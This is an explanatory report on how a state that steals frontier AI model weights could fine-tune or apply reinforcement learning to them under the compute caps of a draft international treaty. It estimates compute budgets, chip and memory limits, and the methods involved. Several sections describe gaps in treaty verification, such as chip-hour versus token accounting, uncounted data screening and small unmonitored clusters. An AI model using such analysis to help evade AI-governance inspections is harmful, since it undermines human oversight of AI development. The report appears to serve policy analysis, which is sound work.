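# Fine-tuning and reinforcement learning on stolen AI models under a treaty cap on training compute

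## Training compute caps and stolen model weights

A training compute cap is a legal limit on how much computation a developer may use to train an artificial intelligence (AI) model. Researchers who want an international halt to the most advanced AI development have drafted treaties around such caps, though none is in force. The drafts assume that making a more capable model requires more computation. Theft undermines that assumption, because a state that copies a finished model from its developer gets the result of an enormous training run without carrying one out. The state can then train the copy further with far less computation than the original needed. The effectiveness of a cap therefore depends on how much this further training can improve the model.

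### How developers make a frontier model

A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models of its day. It is stored as one or more files containing a very long list of numbers called weights. When a user types a question, the computer converts the words into numbers, combines these with the weights in a long series of multiplications and additions, and converts the result back into words. Anyone who has a copy of the weights, a fairly short program to run them and enough chips can use the model and train it further.

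Training adjusts a model's weights to improve its output. Developers begin with pre-training, usually the largest stage. The model receives a passage of text and predicts the next token (a word or a piece of one), and the training program then shifts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. After trillions of predictions, the model has picked up grammar, facts, programming languages and a good deal of reasoning, because all of these help it predict text. It is still awkward to use, however. It may respond to a question with a list of similar questions, because many web pages continue that way.

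Post-training is everything developers do to a model after pretraining. They fine-tune it on chosen examples of good answers so that it responds as an assistant would. They also use reinforcement learning (RL), in which the model attempts a task many times, a program or a judge scores each attempt, and training adjusts the weights to favour whatever scored well. Finally, they add software called a scaffold, which lets the model search the web, run code or keep notes without changing its weights.

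Compute is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication of two numbers. Processing a token takes a roughly fixed number of operations for every weight in use, so total compute grows with the size of the model and the amount of text. A large frontier training run may take about 10^26 FLOP.

### The MIRI draft

In November 2025, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues published *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, the full text of a possible treaty with commentary on each article. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), an American organisation whose researchers expect that building superintelligence (AI far better than humans at all cognitive tasks) with present methods would lead to human extinction. Under the treaty, a coalition led by the United States and China would hold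 AI capabilities roughly where they are, possibly for decades, until researchers know how to proceed safely.

The draft bans training runs above 10^24 FLOP and post-training runs above 10^23 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP that stay within those limits need a declaration and approval in advance, and inspectors may monitor them. Smaller runs are unrestricted.

| Size of the run | Training a new model | Post-training | Time on 16 H100 chips |
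|---|---|---|---|
| Below 10^22 FLOP | Free | Free | Up to a week |
| 10^22 to 10^23 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Approval and monitoring | A week to 73 days |
| 10^23 to 10^24 FLOP | Approval and monitoring | Ban | 73 days to two years |
| Above 10^24 FLOP | Ban | Ban | More than two years |

The H100 is an Nvidia AI chip. Sixteen of them cost about $500,000 in 2025, and a cluster of that size is the largest the draft allows outside monitored facilities. The times in the table assume the chips always run at their rated speed. In practice they run slower, so real runs would take longer.

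Scher and colleagues count any training of a model created before the agreement took effect as post-training, whatever the method. The definition does not depend on who owns the model, so a state that steals a pre-agreement model and trains it further faces the same limit of 10^23 FLOP as the model's developer. Changes that leave the weights alone, such as better prompts, do not count as training.

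The draft allows people to keep using the older models and modifying them in small ways, mostly because there is no way of getting the models back. Scher and colleagues estimate that between 50 and 100 models had been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, and the developers of many of these had published the weights. The draft's restrictions are meant to prevent large modifications to such models.

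A party that plans a run above 10^22 FLOP must submit its training code, its data and an estimate of the total compute. On-site inspectors from both the United States and China must then approve the run in writing. A related text, *Article IV*, accompanies Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It has the same three numbers but a less demanding procedure. If the treaty's authority does not reply within 30 days, the run may go ahead, unless the authority has given notice that it needs longer.

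### Why the limits are in FLOP

A treaty meant to stop dangerous capabilities would ideally limit capabilities directly, but developers can measure them only once a model exists, which in the worst case is too late. MIRI's companion essay, *Considerations for setting the FLOP thresholds in our example international AI agreement*, argues that compute is the best available proxy. Developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can check it because large runs need many specialised chips, which inspectors can monitor. Compute also tracks cost and, roughly, capability.

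Training compute is only a rough guide to capability. Better data or algorithms can make a small run outperform a larger one, and Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of capability has fallen about threefold each year. This is why their draft restricts research into AI methods as well as training. MIRI also concedes that the relation between compute and capability is "somewhat well studied" only for pre-training, and that the effect of compute spent on post-training or on running the finished model is much less certain. This uncertainty is a problem for a treaty with a separate post-training cap, and it matters a great deal for stolen models.

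MIRI writes that "unfortunately, nobody knows" how much training compute is too much. Scaling laws are formulas that relate pre-training compute to a model's error in predicting text. But prediction error means little until someone ties it to real abilities, and the formulas hold only while algorithms and data quality stay fixed. MIRI therefore describes its limit of 10^24 as a gamble that nobody can build superintelligence with that much compute and the methods that existed before the agreement. It set the limit well below the 2025 frontier, and slightly below what near-frontier open models such as DeepSeek-R1 had used, reasoning that a driver in fog who knows there is a cliff ahead should brake. It expected a training run of that size to cost around a million dollars.

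Even if one accepts the case for caution, little evidence supports the specific number chosen for the training cap, and less supports the post-training limit. Scher and colleagues explain why they want a separate cap for older models, but their commentary on it gives no evidence about what 10^23 FLOP of further training can do.

### What theft changes

Suppose a state steals a model trained with 10^26 FLOP. Copying the file takes no training compute. A model with a trillion weights, stored at two bytes each, takes up about two terabytes, the capacity of an ordinary external hard drive. The same state could lawfully use at most 10^24 FLOP to train a model from scratch, a hundredth of the compute used to train the stolen one. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year, closing that gap would take a little over four years, and the draft treaty's research restrictions are meant to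 prevent such improvements.

Models trained with more compute would still tend to be more capable, but theft means that inspectors cannot reliably infer a state's AI capability from the compute it has used. They could account for every chip in the country, find no training run above the cap, and still be wrong about which models its government has.

But the hundredfold figure overstates what the thief gains. The draft lets every state keep using open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights for download, including models far above the cap. In a joint report on Chinese AI models, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) lists "near-frontier performance" among the reasons American companies adopt open-weight models from China. A state without a stolen model would start from a model like these. The thief therefore gains only the difference between the best open model and the best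 secret one when the freeze begins, which could be large or small.

The state may use up to 10^23 FLOP for further training, a thousandth of the compute already used to train the stolen model. Whether this cap limits the state depends on how much capability a FLOP of reinforcement learning on well-chosen tasks adds compared with a FLOP of pre-training on web text. If the two added the same amount, the further training would change almost nothing, and the state would stay at about the stolen model's level. But they may differ, and MIRI admits it is uncertain how they compare.

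The draft also assumes that existing models are tolerable. MIRI judged in late 2025 that frontier models were not yet dangerous in the relevant sense. Scher and colleagues add that once someone has trained a model that can cause a catastrophe merely by running, governments would have to control its use as well as further training. Their draft does not attempt to control use. If a freeze came after such a model existed, a thief who stole it would have a dangerous tool even without improving it.

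### What a thief could take

Stolen material comes in several forms, and they are worth different amounts under a cap.

The finished model is the most immediately useful. It includes the results of pre-training and all the developer's post-training, so the thief only needs the chips to run it. It also includes any refusals and habits the developer trained into it. The developer has already done a lot of reinforcement learning, so the easiest gains from more of it may be gone.

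Developers also save checkpoints, which are copies of the weights at particular points in training. A checkpoint from just before reinforcement learning has nearly all the knowledge from pre-training but little of the skill at long tasks that the model gains later. A thief with only this checkpoint would have to train the model to do long tasks within 10^23 FLOP, though the developer may have used far more compute for the same stage. However, the model would not yet have been shaped for a particular product, and some trainers would prefer that as a starting point.

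Unlike model weights, training code and training tasks provide no capability by themselves. They are valuable because they save labour. Reinforcement learning needs many tasks with reliable scoring, and developers build these with staff time, experiments and money, none of which count towards a FLOP cap. A state that stole both the finished model and the tasks used to train it could make much better use of a small compute allowance than one that stole only the weights.

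Some of this know-how can leak even if no files are stolen. The Indian Express' *OpenAI employees warned about operational security lapses for years* cites people familiar with OpenAI's practices, who said anyone with access to the company's code could see the technical details of many of its projects.

Distillation is different from stealing weights, although news reports often call it theft. A firm that distils a model sends it many questions and trains its own model on the answers. American security agencies warned in September 2026 that six companies based in China had done this on a large scale to models including Claude and GPT, according to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). The House Homeland Security Committee attributes much of China's apparent progress to capabilities extracted from American models. The distiller never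 holds the original weights, so it still has to train the imitation. That training counts towards a cap, whereas copying the weights does not.

### Whether anyone has stolen frontier weights

As of December 2026, no developer or government appears to have publicly confirmed the theft of a frontier model's weights. The nearest case involves Fireworks AI, an American company that hosts models for other firms and was breached twice in October 2026. In the first breach, intruders used stolen internal credentials to reach "secrets, datasets and incomplete models" in a limited number of customer accounts, according to Claims Journal's *Nvidia-Backed Fireworks AI Notifies Customers of Its Second Hack in Weeks* (2026). Inc. Russia likewise lists model weights among the data that Fireworks described as compromised in its 9 November statement.

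So somebody probably took model weights that autumn. But the models belonged to Fireworks' customers, and the company mostly serves open models, so many of them may have been tuned versions of weights that anyone can download. Investigators traced the earlier breach to a criminal group with financial motives, according to Greig (2026), *AI company Fireworks says hackers stole data, billing info during October breaches*, so a state does not seem to have been behind it.

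Incidents at frontier developers have so far involved internal company information. On 13 October federal agents arrested an OpenAI engineer, whom prosecutors charged with hiding a recording device in an executive conference room. OpenAI has no indication so far that he improperly obtained weights or source code, according to Lebanon24's *بعد فضيحة إنفيديا… من يحمي أسرار الذكاء الاصطناعي الأميركي؟*, an Arabic summary of a Vox report. Lebanon24 also describes an intrusion at Anthropic by the founders of a start-up, who reached the company's internal messages in less than 12 hours. A former OpenAI researcher said that such messages can reveal how a company trains its models even if the intruders never get the weights.

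None of this shows that frontier weights are safe. An intelligence service that had copied them would have strong reasons to keep the theft secret, and the developer might not know about it. A stolen frontier model is still a hypothetical case, but a plausible one.

### Three senses of surpassing the original

Whether a stolen model could surpass the original depends on what one means by surpassing.

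A derivative is a model that someone makes by further training another developer's weights. It surpasses the original in one domain if it does better on some class of tasks, such as finding flaws in software, even if its other abilities get worse. It surpasses the original in general if it does better on most of the kinds of tasks that people use such models for, without serious losses elsewhere. In both cases, the original is the model as it was on the day of the theft. A derivative surpasses the developer if it beats the best model the original developer has by the time the derivative is ready, and the developer may have improved its models since the theft.

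MIRI says that its main purpose is to prevent superintelligence, and that holding everyone below the existing frontier is a precaution, because nobody can say how far above the frontier the danger begins. A derivative that is slightly better than the original in general would use up some of that safety margin and perhaps do no other harm. A derivative that is better in only one domain could be worse if that domain were AI research, since MIRI expects widespread access to this ability to make the ban on research harder to verify.

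Surpassing the developer is usually a thief's hardest goal. While the thief works on its copy, the developer trains a successor with more chips and better methods. If algorithms improve threefold in a year, a thief with a year-old model is behind by that factor before counting the developer's new hardware. A modest post-training run would have to make up for both and then improve the model further.

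A freeze on frontier training removes most of the difficulty of surpassing a developer with its own stolen model. The developer may no longer pre-train a successor above 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of what its last model used. Unless the authorities grant it an exemption, its best lawful general model is likely to be the one it had when the agreement took effect, plus up to 10^23 FLOP of post-training. If the thief took that model, both start with the same weights and the same post-training allowance, so the thief only has to use its allowance better to surpass the developer.

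The developer would still have advantages. It knows the model, it employs the people who trained it, and it has the tasks and scoring programs unless the thief took those too. It may also have finished a newer model in secret between the theft and the freeze. In that case, the thief would start behind and have only 10^23 FLOP to catch up.

However, a developer that obeys the treaty must also give up research into better training methods, while a state willing to steal might continue it. Unlike compute use, a better training method need not leave traces in chips and electricity. Scher and colleagues single out innovations that make much better use of fine-tuning compute as a major risk to the agreement, and they warn that such a discovery could come with little notice.

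## How much post-training fits under a cap

For reinforcement learning, a limit of 10^23 FLOP is easier to judge when converted into rollouts, which are complete attempts by the model at a task. The number of rollouts that fit under a cap depends mainly on the size of the model and the length of each attempt.

### The cost of one token

When a model processes a token, each weight in use takes part in one multiplication and one addition, so a model with N such weights uses about 2N FLOP. Training starts with the same step, then works backwards through the layers to find how each weight affected the result. This backward pass makes two calculations at every layer, one for the layer's own weights and one for the signal it passes to the previous layer, so it takes about 4N FLOP more. *Scaling Behaviors of LLM Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2025) gives the standard total of 6N FLOP per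 training token.

Fine-tuning on existing text costs only the 6N. In reinforcement learning the model has to write the text first, at 2N per token. For T tokens, the total is:

FLOP = 2NT (generation) + 6NT (training) = 8NT

*A Model Can Help Itself* (2025) uses the same count for a method in which a model trains on its own answers.

N is the number of active parameters, the weights a model uses to process each token. Older designs use all their weights for every token. Many large recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many specialised blocks. DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from December 2024, has 671 billion weights but uses only 37 billion per token, so training it takes about as much compute per token as training a model that uses all of its 37 billion weights.

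### Tokens and rollouts under the two limits

Dividing the draft treaty's limits by 8N gives the following budgets.

| Active parameters | Limit | Tokens | Rollouts of 20,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 32 billion | 10^22 FLOP | 39 billion | 2 million |
| 32 billion | 10^23 FLOP | 390 billion | 20 million |
| 200 billion | 10^22 FLOP | 6.2 billion | 310,000 |
| 200 billion | 10^23 FLOP | 62 billion | 3.1 million |

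Twenty thousand tokens are roughly 15,000 words, enough for a long mathematical argument or a modest programming task. Longer tasks allow fewer attempts. At 200,000 tokens per attempt, the model with 200 billion active parameters could make about 310,000 attempts under the post-training cap, and 31,000 in a run small enough to need no approval.

Trainers usually have the model try each task several times, because the model learns from the difference between good and bad attempts. At 16 attempts per task, 3.1 million rollouts would be enough for one pass through about 195,000 tasks, which is a lot for anyone to write and check.

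### DeepSeek-R1 as a test case

DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model that DeepSeek built from V3 and released in January 2025, looks like a good test of the formula. *What went into training DeepSeek-R1*, by the AI research organisation Epoch AI, estimates that the main reinforcement learning run used 6.1 × 10^23 FLOP and about 2 trillion tokens. The formula gives 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP (2 trillion tokens × 37 billion active parameters × 8).

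Epoch AI had no measurement of the run and reached its figure by much the same multiplication, so the nearly perfect match is not evidence that either figure is right. It assumed 8,000 training steps, with 1,024 questions per step, 64 answers per question and 4,000 tokens per answer. Its factor of 8 also agrees partly by accident. Epoch AI counted 4N for generation, because DeepSeek-V3 uses an unusual amount of computation to look back over earlier text, and added 4N for the backward pass.

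Epoch AI had taken the numbers of questions and answers from DeepSeek's earlier work and warned that they were the weakest part of the estimate. Later that year, Guo, Yang and colleagues (2025) published the actual numbers in *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*. The main run, which produced R1-Zero, had 10,400 steps, each with 32 questions and 16 answers per question. That makes 512 rollouts per step, compared with the 65,536 Epoch AI had assumed. The whole run had 5.3 million rollouts, about a hundredth of the total Epoch AI had assumed.

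DeepSeek also disclosed that it limited answers to 32,768 tokens for the first 8,200 steps and 65,536 after that. If every answer had reached its limit, the run would have produced 211 billion tokens and used 6.3 × 10^22 FLOP by the formula. With Epoch AI's average of 4,000 tokens, it would have used about 6 × 10^21. The true average was probably higher than 4,000, since answers became much longer once DeepSeek raised the limit. A reasonable range for R1-Zero is therefore 6 × 10^21 to 6 × 10^22 FLOP, between a hundredth and a tenth of the older estimate.

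R1-Zero's training turned a base model into a strong mathematical reasoner. The older estimate put that run at six times the draft treaty's post-training cap, but by DeepSeek's own numbers it fits, so the cap looks less restrictive than it did. If the model's answers were short enough on average, the run may even have used less than 10^22 FLOP, the level below which the draft requires no approval.

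The hours the chips ran give a second, higher estimate of the compute. The paper's supplement reports 101,000 chip-hours for R1-Zero, 5,000 for creating fine-tuning data and 41,000 for R1 itself, all on H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. If the chips averaged 30% of their rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, the total of 147,000 hours comes to about 1.6 × 10^23 FLOP and R1-Zero's share alone to 1.1 × 10^23, both over the cap.

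The most likely explanation is that the chips ran well below 30%. Even the highest token count implies only about 17%. DeepSeek's system generated 8,192 answers at a time and then trained on them in 16 steps, so the run consisted of 650 rounds over 198 hours, or about 18 minutes each. Epoch AI reports that DeepSeek served R1 to customers at around 50 tokens per second. At that speed, one answer of 32,768 tokens takes 11 minutes, and chips that finish shorter answers sooner may sit mostly idle until it is done. So the same training run can appear to comply with the treaty or break it, depending on whether an inspector counts tokens or chip-hours.

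### Other published runs

Epoch AI collected figures for two more reasoning models from 2025. Microsoft's Phi-4-reasoning, with 14 billion weights, went through 90 steps of reinforcement learning, with 64 problems per step and 8 attempts at each problem. Epoch AI read off a graph that each attempt took about 10,000 tokens, which gives a total of about 460 million tokens and 5 × 10^19 FLOP, or 1/2,000 of the post-training cap. Nvidia's Llama-Nemotron Ultra, with 253 billion weights, used 140,000 H100-hours. Epoch AI converted this to 1.5 × 10^23 FLOP by assuming the chips ran at 30% of their rated speed. At 20% the total would be 1.0 × 10^23, so whether the run would have been legal under the cap depends on the assumed efficiency.

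Both developers had first fine-tuned their models on reasoning examples written by other models, so these runs did not have to teach reasoning from scratch. A thief who starts from a finished frontier model has a similar advantage.

Some post-training runs disclosed in 2026 were also small. *Achieving Gold-Medal-Level Olympiad Reasoning via Simple and Unified Scaling* (2026) describes SU-01, a mathematics model with 3 billion active parameters. Its reinforcement learning stage had 200 steps, each with 128 problems and 8 attempts per problem. Even if every attempt had reached the limit of 160,000 tokens, the stage would have used about 8 × 10^20 FLOP by the formula. *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model* (2026) describes a model for Indian languages whose final reinforcement learning run took 763 H200 chip-hours, or about 8 × 10^20 FLOP at 30% of rated speed.

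| Run | Published scale | Estimated FLOP | Time on 16 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phi-4-reasoning (2025) | 46,000 rollouts | 5 × 10^19 | 3 hours |
| SU-01 (2026) | 205,000 rollouts | Up to 8 × 10^20 | Up to 2 days |
| Indian-language model (2026) | 763 H200-hours | 8 × 10^20 | 2 days |
| DeepSeek-R1-Zero (2025) | 5.3 million rollouts, 101,000 H800-hours | 6 × 10^21 to 1.1 × 10^23 | 9 months |
| Llama-Nemotron Ultra (2025) | 140,000 H100-hours | 1.5 × 10^23 | 12 months |

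The last column is the published chip-hours divided by 16. For the two runs without published hours, the figure is an estimate based on 30% of an H100's rated speed. These figures don't account for whether the model would fit on 16 chips.

The table shows how much compute some successful runs needed. These runs are not a fair sample of the frontier, and a frontier developer may have used far more. In 2025 Epoch AI found that most leading developers had disclosed little about their reasoning training, and it expected them to expand that training quickly.

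In several of these projects, reinforcement learning was a small part of the post-training. The Indian-language model took 763 hours of reinforcement learning, 17,000 hours of fine-tuning and about 35,000 hours of further next-word training, most of it on 974 billion tokens of text. At 30% of the chips' rated speed, all of this took roughly 6 × 10^22 FLOP, which would fit under the cap. A larger model would have less room. The SU-01 paper reports that DeepSeek trained its V3.2 model on a further 944 billion tokens before reinforcement learning began. If V3.2 has the same 37 billion active parameters as V3, that step alone took about 2.1 × 10^23 FLOP, about twice the post-training cap. A state with a large stolen model would therefore reach the cap sooner by training it on vast amounts of new text than by repeating R1-Zero's training.

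### Chips and days

The draft treaty allows at most 16 H100 chips outside monitored facilities, so time limits training there as well as FLOP. MIRI's figure of 730 days for 10^24 FLOP on 16 H100s, or 73 days for the post-training cap, implies about 10^15 operations per second per chip. An H100 reaches that only at its full rated speed in 16-bit arithmetic, or at half its rated speed in 8-bit arithmetic. Scher and colleagues assume 8-bit arithmetic at 50% of rated speed in their cost estimates.

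Reinforcement learning rarely runs that efficiently. At 30% of their peak 16-bit speed, 16 chips would take about 240 days to perform 10^23 FLOP and 24 days to perform 10^22. DeepSeek finished R1-Zero in just over eight days because it had 512 chips. A state with that many chips in a monitored facility could use its whole allowance in a couple of weeks, so time would hardly limit its training.

Estimating a run's FLOP from chip-hours can also give too high a figure. In *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025) trained a model with 8 billion weights for 7,400 steps, which took 100,000 hours on Nvidia's GB200 chips. If they used their standard batch of 768 rollouts, with at most 16,384 tokens each, the formula gives no more than 6 × 10^21 FLOP. An inspector who knew only the hours, and assumed the slower H100 running at 30% of its rated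 speed, would estimate about 1.1 × 10^23 FLOP, which could be too high by a factor of 18 or more.

### Why a large model may not fit

Compute depends on the active parameters, but memory depends on all of them, because every expert must be loaded in case the next token uses it. An H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, so 16 of them have 1.28 terabytes. In a common set-up, training all of a model's parameters takes about 16 bytes for each one: two for the parameter, two for the correction to it, and 12 for a more precise copy and running averages of past corrections. A model with 32 billion parameters then needs about half a terabyte, which fits on 16 H100s, but one with 200 billion needs 3.2 terabytes, which is too much. DeepSeek-V3 would need nearly 11 terabytes, the memory of more than 130 H100s.

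Processing text takes additional memory. *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed Reasoning Language Models* (2026) lists memory for the intermediate results of training and for the buffers that generation needs. A stolen model with a trillion weights at two bytes each would not fit in the memory of 16 H100s, even before training. Engineers can store the weights less precisely, or freeze them and train only a small set of added weights. These methods save memory but can reduce quality somewhat or limit how much the model changes.

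A fine-tuning run can use many chips but little compute. *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) describes a run that fine-tuned all the weights of DeepSeek-V4-Flash in 800 steps of 128 examples, with at most 8,192 tokens per example. That is at most about 840 million tokens. Even if the model had 100 billion active parameters, the run would have taken only about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, a twentieth of the amount that needs approval. The run used 128 Huawei Ascend 910C chips, and the draft treaty would require a cluster of that size to be in a monitored facility.

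A large model that just fits in memory will also train slowly. To produce a token, a chip must read the active weights from memory, which can take longer than the calculation. Chips can use each reading for many rollouts at once, but every rollout needs memory for its own text so far. If the weights take up nearly all the memory, the chips can handle only a few rollouts at a time and are idle most of the time. For this reason, *Welfare, Improvability, and Variance* (2026) assumes a lower rate for rollouts than the 40% of rated speed it assumes for ordinary training. Mixture-of-experts models add another delay, because tokens must travel between chips to reach the right expert. Epoch AI estimates that DeepSeek reached only about 23% of rated speed when pre-training V3, a mixture-of-experts model, on 2,048 chips and with a great deal of engineering.

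The 16-chip limit could therefore restrict a thief with a very large model more than the FLOP limit does. This depends on inspectors finding any larger cluster, and MIRI admits that even a cluster of 16 H100s "probably isn't reliably monitorable".

### What the formula leaves out

Many training methods run the text through a model additional times. Some compare the model's current behaviour with that of an older, frozen copy, to keep it from changing too fast. *sGPO* (2026) counts 2N for this, for a total of 10N per token. Recalculating the probabilities that the model gave its own words before the update adds another 2N. With both, the total is 12N per token, and 10^23 FLOP covers a third fewer tokens than in the table of budgets. If a second model grades the answers, its compute is added to this total.

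Long rollouts take more compute per token, because the model applies attention to all the earlier tokens each time it generates a new one. The increase depends on the model's design. According to Epoch AI, attention in DeepSeek-V3 takes as much compute as the work with the weights once there are about 5,000 earlier tokens, whereas in Meta's Llama 3 70B this happens only at about 50,000. In a rollout of 20,000 tokens, each token has 10,000 earlier tokens on average, so generation with DeepSeek-V3 would take about 6N per token instead of 2N. That alone raises the total from 8N to 12N.

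But 8N can also be too high, because the model isn't trained on every token it processes. If all the attempts at a task receive the same score, many systems discard them because there is nothing to compare. An agent, a model that works through a task in many steps with tools, also processes tool results and sometimes rereads earlier text. *Divergent Paths* (2026) counts processed tokens and trained-on tokens separately for agents built on a model with about 8 billion weights, and finds that generation took 89% of the FLOP. On those figures, each processed token took only about 2.25N FLOP, so the same budget would cover about three and a half times as many tokens as it would at 8N, though the model would learn from only a small share of them.

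The formula covers one successful run, but developers seldom succeed on the first attempt. *Vector Policy Optimization* (2026) reports 1,850 chip-hours for its published experiments and about 4,500 once preliminary and failed runs are included. The team that built Olmo 3, an open model, ran each stage of post-training several times to find good settings. *Olmo 3* (2025) also reports that testing the saved versions used a larger share of the compute in post-training than in pre-training.

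Finally, some of the work does not happen on AI chips. Checking a mathematical answer takes almost no computation, but checking a program means running it, often on ordinary processors in an isolated environment. *INTELLECT-3* (2025), the report on a model from the American company Prime Intellect, has a section on the system that runs code during training. Slow checks can leave the AI chips idle. Guo and colleagues say that long evaluation times kept them from applying reinforcement learning to software engineering on a large scale, and that R1 therefore improved little over V3 on such tasks. A state in the same position would need many ordinary computers, which the draft treaty's limits on training FLOP and AI chips do not cover.

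## Fine-tuning on specialised data

A state can also use its post-training allowance to fine-tune the stolen model on existing text, such as manuals, source code, test reports or worked solutions. This is simpler than reinforcement learning because the model doesn't have to generate attempts and nobody has to score them. It is also the natural way to use secret records, which a government may have and the developer probably lacked.

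### Methods and costs

In supervised fine-tuning, a trainer collects examples of a task, each with a good response, and trains the model to predict the responses token by token. This takes the usual 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. A fine-tuning set may hold only a few thousand examples of one kind of task, and training usually makes several passes over them.

Continued pre-training uses running text instead of examples, and far more of it. It also takes 6N FLOP per token, where N is the number of active parameters. Training a model with 200 billion active parameters on 10 billion specialised tokens therefore takes about 1.2 × 10^22 FLOP, just over the level at which the draft treaty requires approval and roughly an eighth of its post-training cap. The whole cap would allow about 83 billion tokens. Returns diminish as training continues. Cursor's *Composer 2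 Technical Report* (2026) shows that a coding model's prediction error fell in proportion to the logarithm of the training compute, so each further gain of the same size required multiplying the compute again.

A low-rank adapter is a cheaper way of doing either kind of training. Most of a model's weights sit in large rectangular tables called matrices. A matrix of 10,000 by 10,000 has 100 million weights. Instead of changing them, the trainer freezes the matrix W and adds the product of two thin matrices, B (10,000 by 16) and A (16 by 10,000):

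W' = W + BA

The product has the same shape as W, but B and A together contain only 320,000 numbers, about 0.3% as many as W. The narrow dimension, here 16, is called the rank, and it limits how complicated a change the adapter can make.

Adapters save less compute than one might expect from these numbers. The text still has to pass forward through all the active weights (2N), and the error signal has to pass back through them (2N). The training program skips only the corrections to the frozen weights, so compute falls from 6N to about 4N per token. The larger saving is in memory, because a frozen weight takes two bytes instead of 16. A model with 200 billion total weights needs a little over 0.4 terabytes instead of 3.2, plus working memory, and should fit on 16 H100s, the draft's limit for unmonitored clusters.

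| Training a model with 200 billion active parameters | Tokens processed | FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning on 1,000 examples of 10,000 tokens, five passes | 50 million | 6 × 10^19 |
| The same with an adapter | 50 million | 4 × 10^19 |
| Adapter on a specialised collection of text | 10 billion | 8 × 10^21 |
| Continued pre-training on the same collection | 10 billion | 1.2 × 10^22 |
| Continued pre-training up to the post-training cap | 83 billion | 10^23 |

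The same 10 billion tokens fall just below the approval threshold with an adapter and just above it without one.

Researchers haven't settled whether training adapters works as well as full fine-tuning. *A Survey of Test Time Scaling for Reasoning* (2025) cites one comparison in which the two methods performed similarly, and another in which a model trained with adapters did not learn to correct itself. The second comparison used only artificial data and GPT-2 small, a tiny model by current standards, so it is weak evidence about frontier models.

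### What a few examples can do

Fine-tuning on a small number of examples can substantially improve a model's performance. In *s1*, Muennighoff, Yang and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a general-purpose model from the Chinese company Alibaba, on 1,000 questions with worked reasoning. They tested it on the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition for strong American high-school students. It solved 8 before fine-tuning and 15 afterwards. It solved 17 when the researchers also made it reason for longer by inserting the word "Wait" whenever it would have stopped. On a set of PhD-level science questions, fine-tuning alone raised its score from 49% to 57%.

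The training took 26 minutes on 16 H100s. At 30% of the chips' rated speed, that is about 7 × 10^18 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the amount that needs approval under the draft. *m1* (2025) describes a similar method for medical questions, with training times from minutes on 8 H100s to a few hours on 16.

A thousand examples can't contain much mathematics, so the model must have had most of the necessary knowledge already. Two other results in *s1* support this. An automatic grader judged only 54% of the worked solutions correct, which suggests that the model was mainly learning to reason at length and check its work often. Training on the full pool of 59,000 questions also brought no substantial further gain. The choice of examples mattered more than their number. Scores on the AIME were about 30% lower when the 1,000 examples were picked at random, or for length or variety alone.

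*LIMO* (Ye, Huang and colleagues, 2025) hypothesises that if pre-training has already given a model the knowledge a field requires, a few well-made demonstrations are enough to bring out complex reasoning. Its model scored 57.1% on the AIME after training on 817 examples. The paper compares this with 6.5% for earlier fine-tuned models that used about a hundred times as much data. Those models were trained on different examples, so the difference doesn't measure what the 817 examples added.

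Selecting a small training set can also take a lot of computation. Ye and colleagues chose their 817 problems from tens of millions, first using a model with 7 billion weights to remove the easy ones. If the model made three attempts of 1,000 tokens each at 10 million problems, this screening alone used about 4 × 10^20 FLOP, more than 50 times the compute of the s1 training run. Screening doesn't change any weights, so on a plain reading of the draft it would not count as training.

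The main difficulty in fine-tuning a stolen, finished frontier model is finding a better teacher. The s1 model learned from worked solutions by one of Google's Gemini models and scored 57% on the AIME, compared with 60% for the Gemini model. The *s1* paper also lists a model that DeepSeek fine-tuned on 800,000 examples connected with R1. That model scored 73%, compared with 80% for R1. In both cases, imitation brought a weaker model most of the way to a stronger one. A thief who holds the strongest model has nothing stronger to imitate except human experts, who are slow and expensive.

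A thief who has only a checkpoint from before reinforcement learning, however, could fine-tune it on examples written by any good open reasoning model. A run of this size might recover a useful part of the reasoning skill that the developer added later.

### New knowledge and forgetting

Demonstrations cannot bring out facts that the model never learned. If its pre-training text contained nothing about a particular radar, the trainer has to supply that knowledge, which can damage what the model learned earlier.

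*Collaborative Parameter Learning* (2026) reports an experiment in which researchers tested several models on a set of questions, then trained each model on the ones it got wrong. The models learned the new answers but began to fail on questions they had previously answered correctly. Much the same happened with adapters, even though the original weights stayed frozen. The forgetting was concentrated in questions that conflicted strongly with the ones being trained on, meaning that a weight change that helped with one hurt performance on the other.

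*Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It* (2026) connects this kind of loss with hallucination, in which a model states something false as if it were true. The experiments use isolated facts, such as the capital of a state, because learning one of them should not help with any other. They leave some facts that the model knows well out of training and test it on them afterwards. If the model gets these wrong, it has forgotten them. For a military user, this could be worse than a simple gap in the model's knowledge, because the errors appear in subjects on which the model used to be reliable.

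How much a model forgets depends partly on the fine-tuning method. In most projects, people or other models write the training text, so its wording differs from what the model would produce itself. *MixSD* (2026) describes using the model's own output to make the training text more like the model's normal writing. Across several models and types of new knowledge, this technique balanced learning and retention substantially better than ordinary fine-tuning.

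These experiments add fairly small sets of separate items. Continued pre-training on a large collection may give different results, because important facts appear there many times in different words. Trainers also commonly mix in general text so that the model keeps its older knowledge, and this text uses part of the compute allowance. If half the text were general, the run with 10 billion specialised tokens would use 2.4 × 10^22 FLOP instead of 1.2 × 10^22.

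How much the forgetting matters depends on the state's aim. A state that wants a derivative for one military task may not mind if it gets worse at unrelated tasks, such as writing French poetry. Forgetting is a more serious obstacle if the state wants a derivative that is better than the original in general.

### What a state's own records could add

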